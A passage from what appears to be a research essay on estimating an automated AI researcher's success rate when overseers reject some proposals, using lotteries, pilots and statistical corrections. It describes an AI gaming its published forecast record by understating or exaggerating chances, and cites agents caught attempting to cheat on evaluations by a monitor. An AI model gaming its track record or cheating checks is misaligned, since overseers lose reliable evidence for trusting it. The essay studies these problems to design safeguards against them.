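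Exaggerated chances of success are detectable in a published record, because more than half of the proposals forecast at 50% will fail. Understating the chances of some proposals can improve the record, because those proposals are rejected and never scored. Suppose an AI believes that 90 proposals each have a 60% chance of success and another 10 each have a 95% chance. If it forecasts honestly and all 100 are tried, its average Brier score is about 0.22. If it instead forecasts 49% for the 90 and the overseer rejects them, its published score improves to about 0.05, but about 54 of the rejected proposals would have succeeded.

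The laboratory should therefore publish the number of unscored forecasts and the distribution of all forecasts, including those for rejected proposals. A cluster just below the cut-off may mean the AI is avoiding tests, and one just above it may mean the AI is exaggerating to win approval. The models in Kanke's study had no such reason to shift their forecasts, so their accuracy may not carry over to a laboratory where forecasts influence approval.

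A less demanding safeguard than a lottery is to randomise whether overseers see each forecast, as in the trial suggested earlier, and score only the hidden ones. The AI must not know in advance which forecasts will be hidden. A false forecast then can't affect whether the laboratory scores it, although the AI may still influence the decision through how it writes the proposal. The overseers lose whatever help the hidden forecasts would have given them. Because they still choose which proposals run, the scores still reward the AI for predicting how likely a proposal is to succeed given that it is approved.

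## Running small tests of rejected proposals

A pilot is a small test that takes fewer resources than a full run, so a laboratory that has resources for only 12 full runs in a lottery may be able to pilot all 80 rejected proposals in the worked example. But some ideas pass a pilot and then fail at full scale, and others fail a pilot but would have worked. The laboratory has to estimate how often each happens before it adds pilot results to an AI's track record.

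### Setting an exploratory budget

The laboratory first sets aside computing power for pilots and limits how much each one may use. If the limit is a tenth of a full run, 80 pilots use as much as 8 full runs. The laboratory already runs 200 pieces of work, counting approved proposals and alternatives, so the pilots add 4% to its computing use. Some proposals, like those in Kanke's study, may be small enough to run in full.

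The overseers who rejected the proposals shouldn't control this budget, because a successful pilot suggests that they made a mistake. The AI shouldn't have sole control either, because it benefits when its ideas pass. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes one way to divide the work. AI agents proposed ways to train faults such as deception and sycophancy out of small language models. Before each test, an agent wrote a description of its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the result. Another AI model checked that the code matched the description and followed the rules. Every method then got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and a separate evaluator scored it. The checks were necessary because some agents tried to cheat. Anthropic reports that a monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts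 of their work.

If the budget can't cover every rejected proposal, the laboratory could let the AI pick which ones to pilot. This may find more good ideas, but it again produces a selected sample. Suppose 16 of 80 rejected proposals would work, and the AI picks 20 that include 8 of those 16. Its picks would have a success rate of 40%, twice the rate for all 80. The laboratory could instead choose half the pilots by lottery and let the AI choose the rest, as long as it reports the two groups separately. Comparing them would show whether the AI can tell which rejections were mistakes. Proposals that overseers rejected as unsafe should stay out of both groups unless someone confirms that the small version is safe.

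The laboratory also needs a rule for which proposals go on to a full run. Suppose 70% of proposals that would work pass their pilots, and 20% of those that would not work also pass. The chance that a given proposal would work depends on both its pilot result and how firmly the overseers rejected it.

| Overseers' label | Pilot result | Average number | Would succeed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
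| Borderline | Pass | 14 | 8.4 | 60% |
| Borderline | Fail | 26 | 3.6 | 14% |
| Clear | Pass | 10 | 2.8 | 28% |
| Clear | Fail | 30 | 1.2 | 4% |
| All | Pass | 24 | 11.2 | 47% |
| All | Fail | 56 | 4.8 | 9% |

The alternatives succeed 25% of the time, so a pass justifies a full run for either label, though only barely for a clear rejection. Running the 24 proposals that pass in place of their alternatives produces 11.2 successes instead of 6. The pilots use the resources of 8 full runs, which would have produced about 2 successes at the alternatives' rate, so the net gain is about 3 successes. The overseers can't see these success rates, though, so they would have to estimate them, as they do when setting the odds of a lottery.

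Each proposal should get only one pilot that counts. If the AI could run three and report the best, 49% of the bad proposals would pass instead of 20%, assuming the three results were independent.

### What pilots added to Meta's research agent

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, tested pilots with an AI agent that writes and improves machine-learning programs. At each step, the agent proposed 15 changes to its best program so far, and a selection model chose one to run in full and rejected the other 14. One version of the selection model only read the proposed changes and earlier results, while another also ran pilots.

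To measure the selection model's accuracy, Foster and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of candidates that had already been tried in old runs. They asked the model which candidate in each pair would lead to the better result.

| How the model chose | Picked the better candidate |
|---|---|
| One model's judgement, no experiments | 65% to 67% |
| Three models' judgements, weighed by a further model call | 69% |
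| Pilots, 5 minutes | 79% |
| Pilots, 30 minutes | 83% |
| Pilots, 4 hours | 84% |

The first five minutes of experiments made the biggest difference. The limit was not strict, though, because the system checked the time only after each command finished. The system also told the agent it had 45 minutes, because agents that knew the real limit tended to stop too early.

These accuracy figures have their own selection problem. The "better" candidate was the one that led to the highest score, either directly or through later programs built on it. But the old agent always built on whichever program was ahead, so candidates that started well had more chances to reach a high score. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that this biases their labels. The bias may make pilots in particular look more accurate than they are, because a pilot measures early performance, which also affected how much further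 work a candidate received.

They base their main claims on complete runs instead. The agent had 24 hours on one GPU for each of 20 tasks and repeated each task ten times. A score of 0 matches the worst agent on a task, and a score of 1 matches the best published result.

| How the agent chose which candidate to run | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Judgement alone | 0.711 |
| Judgement and 5-minute pilots | 0.729 |
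| By running every candidate | 0.748 |

Pilots achieved about 70% of the improvement from running every candidate, and judgement alone achieved about 42%. The comparison is, if anything, unfair to pilots, because their time counted towards the 24 hours, while in the last row only the time spent on the chosen candidate counted.

The evidence that pilots beat judgement is weaker than these averages suggest. On a randomly chosen task, a run with either kind of selection beat a run without it about 59% of the time, and both confidence intervals began just above 50%. Pilots also made the agent slower at first than judgement alone did, taking it 15.5 hours rather than 14.9 to reach the score that the unassisted agent reached in 24.

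To finish in time, the agent simplified the candidates' code, and some shortcuts made the pilots less reliable. Training on only part of the data gave worse comparisons. Accuracy also fell when the agent removed the learning-rate schedule, which changes the size of the training steps over time, or simplified how a candidate generated varied copies of its training examples. Many candidates needed these features to work. Repeating a test on several splits of the data didn't consistently help, because the tests often ran out of time. Most other simplifications, such as training for fewer passes over the data, went with higher accuracy. These are only correlations, which Foster and colleagues found by searching the agent's code for keywords, but they suggest that a pilot should keep whatever the proposal depends on and save time elsewhere.

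As with the judges discussed earlier, picking the better of two candidates doesn't show how many would succeed. Foster and colleagues designed their system to rank candidates because models were unreliable at predicting actual scores.

### Correcting the pilots' pass rate

In the worked example, the pilots pass 70% of the 16 proposals that would work and 20% of the 64 that would not. On average, 24 of the 80 proposals pass (11.2 + 12.8). A laboratory that treated every pass as a success would report that 30% of the rejected proposals would have worked, when the true rate is 20%. These invented pilots are about as good as Meta's. Given one proposal that would work and one that would not, comparing their pilot results identifies the one that would work 75% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties.

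The earlier correction for judges that approve too much also works here, if the laboratory knows how often the pilots make each kind of mistake. To derive it, let q again be the success rate the rejected proposals would have had. Let s be the share of good proposals that pass, f the share of bad ones that pass, and p the overall pass rate. Every pass comes from either a good proposal or a bad one, so:

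p = s × q + f × (1 − q) = f + (s − f) × q

Solving for q gives:

q = (p − f) ÷ (s − f) = (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.20

Adding the resulting 16 successes to the 48 among approved proposals gives the true overall rate of 32%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction the same way and calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978.

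Here s − f is 0.5, so the correction doubles any error in the pass rate, whereas it multiplied such errors by six for the judges with the strict prompt. The pass rate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points from chance, so the corrected rate has one of about 9. A lottery with 12 full runs has a standard error of 13 points, and the pilots use only as many resources as 8 full runs.

But the laboratory also has to estimate s and f. To do this, it could also pilot the 120 approved proposals and compare the results with their full runs. The uncertainty in s and f would raise the standard error to about 12 points, and the extra pilots would raise the total resources used to the equivalent of 20 full runs. For a laboratory that wouldn't otherwise pilot its approved proposals, the lottery would then give similar precision with fewer resources.

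*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a corrected estimate can be less accurate than the raw one. That happens here with 200 proposals, where the typical error is about 12 points for the corrected pass rate and about 11 for the raw rate, mostly because the raw rate is 10 points too high on average. The correction becomes worthwhile with a larger record. With 2,000 proposals, the corrected rate's typical error would fall to about 4 points, while the raw rate would still be 10 points too high on average.

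### When pilots mislead more often on rejected proposals

The correction doesn't require rejected proposals to succeed as often as approved ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the correction can stay unbiased even when the cases used to measure the error rates differ from the cases being scored. Fiedler adds the condition that the error rates must be the same in both groups.

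Overseers may often reject a proposal because gains of that kind tend to disappear in larger models. Such a proposal is likely to pass a small test but fail a full run. If overseers are good at spotting these proposals, false passes will be more common among rejected proposals than among approved ones.

The table shows what happens if the laboratory assumes that s is 70% and f is 20% for rejected proposals, as they are for approved ones, when the true rates may differ.

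| Good rejected proposals that pass | Bad rejected proposals that pass | Overall pass rate | Corrected success rate | AI's overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 32% |
| 70% | 30% | 38% | 36% | 38% |
| 50% | 20% | 26% | 12% | 29% |

In the second row, 11.2 good proposals and 19.2 bad ones pass, and the correction gives (0.38 − 0.20) ÷ 0.50, or 36%. The overall rate is then 38%, which is as far from the truth as the imputed rate was, again because the overseers knew something the analyst didn't. In the third row, pilots miss more of the good proposals, so the AI gets too little credit.

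Fiedler found large differences of this kind in a test where AI judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the equivalent of s − f was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

### Full runs for more than the passes

The laboratory can measure the error rates for rejected proposals directly by giving some of them full runs. It will naturally start with the 24 that passed their pilots, of which 11.2 succeed on average. Applying that 47% success rate to all 80 rejected proposals would put the AI's overall rate at 43%, which is further from the truth than the visible rate of 40%. If the laboratory instead assumed that all 56 proposals that failed their pilots would also fail full runs, the overall rate would be slightly too low,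 at 30%, because 4.8 of them would have worked.

The laboratory can solve this by picking proposals with failed pilots at random for full runs. If each has a 1 in 8 chance of being picked, about 7 are run and 0.6 succeed on average. Each success counts as 8, which gives an average of 4.8. Adding the 11.2 successes among the proposals that passed their pilots gives 16, the correct total. The laboratory can also use these runs to measure what share of the good and bad rejected proposals had passed their pilots, so it no longer has to use error rates from the approved ones.

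This plan uses 31 full runs and has a standard error of about 7 points for the rejected proposals. A simple lottery with 31 full runs and equal odds would have a standard error of about 6 points, so the pilots don't make the estimate more precise. They do increase the number of successes from the same number of full runs, from 6.2 to about 11.8.

When a good pilot score leads to a full run, the record should use only the full run's result. The pilot score may be high by luck, as in the self-improvement loops described earlier. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that the same may be true of their agents' best score, which was the highest of about 150.

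### Do small results survive scaling?

In the Anthropic experiment mentioned in the first section, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. The stronger model had only 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and one of the agents' best methods recovered 78% of the performance gap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they also tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved results by 0.5 points, which could have been noise.

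The method required the larger model to clearly prefer one of two answers before training, but its preferences on the production data were too weak. The researchers tried only one way of eliciting these preferences and suspect that a better one might have helped. Because they tested only one method, the experiment can't show how often results from small tests fail to transfer.

Results can fail to transfer to other tasks even when the models stay small. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' two best methods, developed on chat data, recovered 94% and 75% of the gap on maths. On coding, the first recovered 47% and the second made performance worse.

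The August experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner was more encouraging. Their agents' methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used, though the step up to a production model is probably much larger. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 look for ways to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet developed that method on the large model itself, so its success is little evidence of whether results from small tests transfer.

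More detailed evidence comes from optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten of them with AdamW, the standard choice. In models with 0.1 billion parameters, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much data to match the best alternatives, but at 1.2 billion parameters it needed only 1.1 times as much. They predicted that Muon, one of the best alternatives, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. If a proposal's registered threshold were a speedup of 1.2 times at 1.2 billion parameters, an optimiser like this would pass a small pilot and fail the full run.

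Many published speedups were also too large because researchers hadn't tuned AdamW properly. In one widely used setup, changing only AdamW's learning rate could double its speed. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a change to Muon and finds that comparisons without proper tuning overstated the benefit about tenfold. The small remaining benefit grew with model size, but this trend is based on only three sizes, all under 100 million parameters. A pilot budget therefore has to cover tuning the standard method as well as the new one.

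Whether an advantage lasts at larger scale can also depend on what the laboratory measures. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared Muon and AdamW after further training on particular tasks. AdamW did better once the models had enough initial training data, and larger models needed less data per parameter to reach that point. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon kept its advantage per training step in models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, but each step took longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate results in less time. A proposal to "speed up training" could therefore succeed if the laboratory counts steps and fail if it measures time, so the pilot and the full run should use the same measure.

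Small tests have done fairly well at choosing training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets. Using results from models with 150 million parameters, they could predict which of two datasets would be better for a model with 1 billion parameters about 80% of the time. Earlier studies had checked such predictions without training large models on the datasets researchers had rejected, so they also had selective labels.

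Well-chosen training settings can make these tests more reliable. According to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), the correlation between small and large models' rankings of datasets was below 0.75 at standard learning rates, but above 0.92 when the small models used much lower ones.

### Which ideas pilots undersell

Small tests underestimate ideas whose benefits grow with scale, and these can be the most important ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most of the other improvements they tested reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two, and they found little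 sign that these reductions changed with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The estimate relies on extrapolating from models with at most 29 million parameters. The Transformer would still have done better in a small test, but it would have looked much less important than it was. An idea with no benefit at small scale would fail such a test.

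Some ideas also show their benefit only late in training. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) modified Muon by holding the overall size of each block of parameters constant. The new version was slightly worse than the standard one early in training and overtook it only as the learning rate fell. At 1.2 billion parameters, it kept a 20% to 30% speedup over AdamW, compared with about 10% for standard Muon. A pilot that covered only the first part of a full run could have rejected the new version.

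For optimisers, completing a small run is therefore safer than stopping a large one early. But when Magnusson and colleagues compared datasets, stopping a large run early worked as well as completing a smaller one that used the same computing power.

In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers, one method can learn faster while another eventually reaches a higher score. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the score R after an amount of computing C as:

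R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises. Suppose two methods start at 0 and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and gets halfway there in 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.6 and gets halfway there in 3,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first scores 0.25 and the second 0.15. Their scores are equal at 9,000 GPU-hours, and by 100,000 the second scores 0.58 and the first 0.50.

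Fitting this curve to early results can show that the second method has the higher ceiling, but it takes a lot of data. Khatri and colleagues accurately predicted the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its first 50,000 GPU-hours. That is far more than a tenth of a full run, so a laboratory would need a larger pilot budget to use the same approach.

A pilot may also miss an improvement because its measure is too coarse. A small model may get almost every question on a hard test wrong, whichever dataset it learned from. Magnusson and colleagues found that the probability a model gives to the correct answer can show differences that don't appear in its number of correct answers. On several tests, such measures identified the better dataset more than 80% of the time using 0.01% of the computing power of the large run.

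The AI should therefore state in each proposal how it expects the effect to change with scale. If it expects the benefit to appear only in large models, the laboratory can skip the pilot and enter the proposal in the lottery for full runs. If the laboratory piloted such proposals anyway, an AI that specialises in them could score lower than one that proposes small improvements that show up at any scale, even if both AIs' ideas succeed equally often.

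## Combining the results into one track record

A laboratory that has used judges, a lottery and pilots will have several different success rates for the same rejected proposals. Before choosing among them, it needs to separate how often the AI's proposals work from whether the rejected ones would have done better than what the overseers ran instead.

In the worked example, the AI's proposals work 32% of the time. That figure can't settle the second question, because it doesn't depend on how well the alternatives did.

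| Rejected proposals | Would have succeeded | Alternatives that succeeded | Effect of following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 borderline | 12 (30%) | 10 (25%) | 2 more successes |
| 40 clear | 4 (10%) | 10 (25%) | 6 fewer |
| All 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 (25%) | 4 fewer |

The overseers were right on the whole but slightly wrong about the 40 borderline proposals. If they had run those and used alternatives only in place of the clear rejections, they would have had 70 successes, compared with 68 under the present arrangement and 64 from running everything the AI proposed.

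The alternatives replaced only the 80 rejected proposals, so comparing the alternatives' 25% success rate with the approved proposals' 40% doesn't show that the AI has better ideas than the overseers.

The comparison also assumes that proposals and alternatives require the same resources and must meet equally strict thresholds. If a borderline proposal required twice the resources of its alternative, the resources for 40 alternatives would be enough for only 20 proposals, which would produce 6 successes instead of 10.

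### Eight figures for the same 80 proposals

The table collects the figures from earlier sections. The last column subtracts the alternatives' 25%, so the AI looks right when the result is positive and the overseers look right when it is negative.

| Source of the figure | Success rate of rejected proposals | AI's overall rate | Compared with alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 20% | 32% | −5 points |
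| Overseers' belief | 5% | 26% | −20 |
| Imputation from approved proposals | 35% | 38% | +10 |
| Lottery, unweighted | 27% | 35% | +2 |
| Lottery, weighted | 20% | 32% | −5 |
| Lottery among borderline proposals only | 30% | 36% | +5 |
| Pilot passes counted as successes | 30% | 36% | +5 |
| Full runs of proposals that passed pilots | 47% | 43% | +22 |

Five of the seven estimates favour the AI, although the overseers did better. Using the overseers' own belief gives the correct winner but makes their advantage look four times as large as it was.

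The rates for borderline proposals and for proposals that passed their pilots are correct for those groups, but not for all 80.

*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of predicting recovery after cardiac arrest, warns that methods for filling in missing outcomes rest on strong assumptions and that arbitrary design choices can change the results. Someone who wants the AI to look good or bad could therefore pick a method that gives that result. A laboratory should name its main method before any results arrive and publish the estimates from the other methods alongside the main one.

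### Doubly robust estimation

The weighted lottery is right on average but has a standard error of 13 points. Imputation uses information about all 80 proposals, but its answer is 15 points too high. Doubly robust estimation starts from the imputed rate and uses the lottery to correct it.

Let m be the predicted chance that a proposal would succeed. As before, p is its odds in the lottery, R is 1 if it wins and 0 if it doesn't, and Y is its outcome if someone runs it. The analyst records this for each proposal:

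m + R × (Y − m) ÷ p

A proposal that loses the draw counts as its prediction. For a winner, the analyst also adds the prediction's error, multiplied by the usual weight. Since R equals 1 with probability p, the average value is:

m + p × (Y − m) ÷ p = Y

The prediction cancels out, so the estimate is right on average however bad the prediction was. Survey statisticians have used this formula, called the "difference estimator", since the 1970s. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that it is the same as prediction-powered inference, a method now popular in machine learning. The predictions must not depend on which proposals win the draw, a condition that *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) states explicitly. The laboratory should therefore fix the predictions before the draw.

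Suppose the analyst gives every rejected proposal the average imputed rate of 35%.

| Group | Predicted successes | Average winners | Their successes minus predictions | Weight | Correction | Corrected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 14 | 10 | 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 | 4 | −2 | 12 |
| Clear | 14 | 2 | 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5 | 20 | −10 | 4 |
| All | 28 | 12 | −1 | | −12 | 16 |

The corrected rate is 16 out of 80, or 20%. The method is called "doubly robust" because it is unbiased if either the odds or the predictions are accurate, as Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) explain in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*. If the laboratory loses a fifth of the winners' results at random and doesn't adjust the odds, plain weighting gives 16% on average. In that case, doubly robust estimation gives 23% with the flat prediction of 35%, but 20% with predictions of 30% for borderline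 proposals and 10% for clear rejections.

Poor predictions make the estimate less precise. With a separate lottery for each proposal, the variance of the estimated number of successes is the sum of (1 − p) ÷ p × (Y − m)² over all 80 proposals.

| Prediction | Standard error for rejected proposals |
|---|---|
| None (plain weighting) | 13 points |
| 35% for every proposal | 15 points |
| 30% for borderline, 10% for clear | 12 points |

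The 35% prediction adds chance error because the number of winners varies. If no clear rejection wins, the prediction of 14 successes in that group is not corrected. If four win and all four fail, the correction is −28 and the estimate for the group is minus 14 successes. The overseers' belief of 5% is just as far from the true overall rate of 20%, but it would have been a better starting point because most of the chance error comes from the clear rejections, whose true rate is close to 5%.

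*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that cases with large prediction errors and low odds of being selected add the most variance, so the odds should depend on how wrong each prediction is likely to be. If the group predictions are accurate, odds of 18% for borderline proposals and 12% for clear rejections would cut the standard error to 10 points with the same 12 runs.

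Drawing a fixed number of winners also helps. In *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, Skalnes and Oberst (2026) prove that fixing the total never makes this kind of estimate less precise in large samples. In their experiments, clear gains tended to come where predictions were poorly calibrated. Fixing the number within each group helps even more in the worked example. If exactly ten borderline proposals and two clear rejections win, any flat prediction cancels out, and the standard error is 12 points whether the analyst predicts 35% or nothing.

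Another remedy is to use the data to set how much weight the predictions get. *PPI++* (2023) does this, and in its simulations the tuned version is essentially never worse than ignoring the predictions. But Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that estimating the weight adds error when there are few results. For normally distributed data, tuning helps only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of results. With 12 results, that is 0.32. Pass-or-fail outcomes follow a different formula, but the comparison is discouraging because even the correct group rates of 30% and 10% have a correlation of only 0.25 with the outcomes. They also find that the tuned method's confidence intervals tend to be too narrow if it uses the same results to set the weight and make the estimate.

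With better predictions or more data, the gains can be substantial. Dudík and colleagues took nine datasets with complete outcomes, hid most of the outcomes at random with known odds, and repeated this 500 times. Imputation was badly biased. Weighting and doubly robust estimation were unbiased, and doubly robust estimation was the more accurate of the two. *Beyond the Training Distribution* similarly reports wide intervals from weighting alone on records from US intensive-care units.

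These methods don't replace the lottery. If the analyst applies the formula to the 120 approved proposals, using the approval rate at each level of compute as the odds, the prediction errors cancel and the AI's overall rate is again 38%. The overseers' unrecorded knowledge biases both the odds and the predictions.

### When a lottery win displaces the alternative

A laboratory usually has the staff and computing power for one project in each slot, so when a rejected proposal wins the lottery, its alternative doesn't run. The lottery therefore needs few extra resources, but each time the laboratory learns how a rejected proposal turns out, it doesn't learn how the alternative would have turned out.

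Even when the analyst weights both sets of results by their known odds, the difference between the two success rates is harder to estimate than the AI's overall rate. If a proposal's outcome is unrelated to its alternative's, the difference has a standard error of about 14 points, compared with 5 for the overall rate. The true difference is only 5 points in the alternatives' favour, so even with 2,000 proposals, a typical 95% interval would run from 14 points in their favour to 4 points in the AI's. The laboratory would need about 6,000 proposals for a 50% chance of showing that the overseers did better.

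It could instead run both the winning proposal and its alternative. This costs 12 extra projects and reduces the standard error only from 14 points to 13, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the proposals. But there are good reasons to do it anyway:

- Other work may depend on the alternative, so cancelling it would cost more than one result.
- The laboratory may want to know how often the overseers made the wrong choice in a particular case. With 16 successes on one side and 20 on the other, the number of cases where only the AI's proposal would have worked could be anything from 0 to 16.
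- A proposal and its alternative may address the same problem, so that running them side by side shows which approach is better.

Ben-Michael and colleagues face the same difficulty in studying bail decisions. They judge each decision by what would happen if the person were released without paying, but acknowledge that the right decision may depend on the outcome under both options. In research, rejecting a good proposal does no harm if the alternative works equally well. Testing this requires running both projects with full budgets and separate teams, since otherwise each may affect the other's result.

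The laboratory should correct a judge's predictions about rejected proposals using only its errors on proposals, and its predictions about alternatives using only its errors on alternatives. Suppose a judge predicts that 35% of the rejected proposals and 25% of the alternatives will succeed, when the true rates are 20% and 25%. Since the laboratory has far more results for alternatives, it may combine all the judge's errors into one average and subtract that from both predictions. Subtracting the same number from both leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the AI still appears 10 points ahead when it is really 5 points behind. Mozer proves that more data can't remove this kind of bias.

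Ben-Michael and colleagues offer a cautious rule for when to follow an AI if the evidence remains unclear. The human decision stands except in the kinds of case where the AI's choice would do better even under the worst assumptions about missing outcomes. Under this rule, the laboratory would leave the overseers in charge of borderline proposals until it had many more results, and would give up about two successes in every 40 by doing so.

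### What to publish

A real laboratory sees the result of one draw, not the average over many. Suppose its lottery picks ten borderline proposals and two clear rejections, and three of the borderline ones succeed. Its record could look like this:

| Group | Projects run | Success rate (95% interval) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved proposals | 120 of 120 | 40% | Measured |
| Rejected proposals | 12 of 80 | 15% (4% to 49%) | Lottery with known odds |
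| Rejected proposals | None | 33% | Outside judge, calibrated on approved proposals |
| All proposals | 132 of 200 | 30% (26% to 43%) | Measured results and lottery |
| Alternatives | 68 of 80 | 25% | Weighted by known odds |

The lower limits are the successes already seen, since the true rate can't be below them. The upper limits assume that clear rejections might succeed 30% of the time, because two failures are too few to rule that out. On these figures, the rejected proposals did 10 points worse than the alternatives, but the interval extends to 24 points better, so the laboratory can't yet say who was right.

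The judge's estimate has its own row and doesn't affect the total. In their study of cardiac arrest, Shen and colleagues also keep known outcomes separate from experts' guesses, and don't try to produce a single corrected set of outcomes for all patients.

The record should list each of the 68 proposals without results and the reason it was rejected. A reader can then see whether they are mostly expensive, unsafe or in one field. The record should also give the lottery odds, the version of the AI, and the exact question put to any judge.

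Such details mattered when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's case about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the wording and detail of the questions, and earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The review covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. An AI researcher's track record should also be limited to specific versions, because a new version may propose different work.

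Incomplete records may also cause legal problems. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* points out that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and that an assessment based only on observed outcomes may misjudge their accuracy.

### Signs that a record is misleading

Several problems are visible without knowing any of the missing outcomes:

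- The AI's success rate rises while the approval rate falls. If overseers approve 80 proposals instead of 120 and 40 succeed, the visible rate goes from 40% to 50%, perhaps only because the overseers have become stricter.
- One result changes the conclusion. A single success among the clear rejections can do this, so the laboratory should publish the estimate with and without its most heavily weighted result.
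- The lottery fails a test with a known answer. The weighted average of the AI's forecasts for the winners should be close to its actual average forecast for all 80. A large gap suggests that someone interfered with the draw or recorded the wrong odds.
- The predictions make the estimate less precise. Mozer recommends comparing the variance with and without them. The flat prediction of 35% raises the variance by about a quarter, which is a reason to drop it.
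- The judge changed partway through. Mozer notes that companies often update language models without notice, so a correction based on an old version's errors may not suit the new one.
- Safety exclusions become more common after the lottery starts, or lottery winners miss deadlines more often than approved proposals. Overseers may be keeping proposals out of the draw, or teams may be giving up on them early.

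### Choosing a remedy for each kind of proposal

A laboratory doesn't have to treat all its rejected proposals alike.

| Kind of proposal | Suitable remedy | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Run all of them | Teams may not try equally hard |
| Costly | Lottery for full runs, with pilots to find the most promising | Few results, and pilots miss some good ideas |
| Unsafe | Worst-case range | No evidence about the outcome |
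| Hard to measure | Lottery, then blind judging of the finished work | Judges may share the overseers' tastes |

Proposing and running five small experiments cost about $15 in Kanke's study, so 80 experiments would cost about $240. At that price, there is little reason to estimate results instead of running the experiments.

When proposals take a lot of time or compute to test, the choice between pilots and a lottery depends on the laboratory's goal. Pilots are a good way to find more successes in the kind of research Foster and colleagues developed them for, where a single evaluation can take days of GPU time. A lottery is better for measuring the AI's success rate. A laboratory can also use both, with pilot results supplying the predictions for doubly robust estimation. In the worked example, though, even knowing the exact success rate for each combination of overseers' label and pilot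 result would cut the standard error only from 12 points to 11.

Unsafe proposals belong in the AI's overall success rate, where they widen the range, but not in the comparison with alternatives, because running them was never an acceptable choice. A safe, scaled-down version can be worth testing, but the laboratory should record it as a separate proposal, since its success wouldn't show that the original would have worked.

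Some proposals, such as a suggestion to develop a new theory or explore an unfamiliar topic, have no sensible threshold for success. The laboratory can still choose some of them by lottery, carry them out, and ask judges to compare the finished work with finished alternatives without knowing which is which. The judges should see finished work because Si and colleagues found that reviewers' scores for an idea can change a lot once someone has carried it out. These comparisons should not count toward the success rate, because a judge can prefer one project to another even if neither succeeded.
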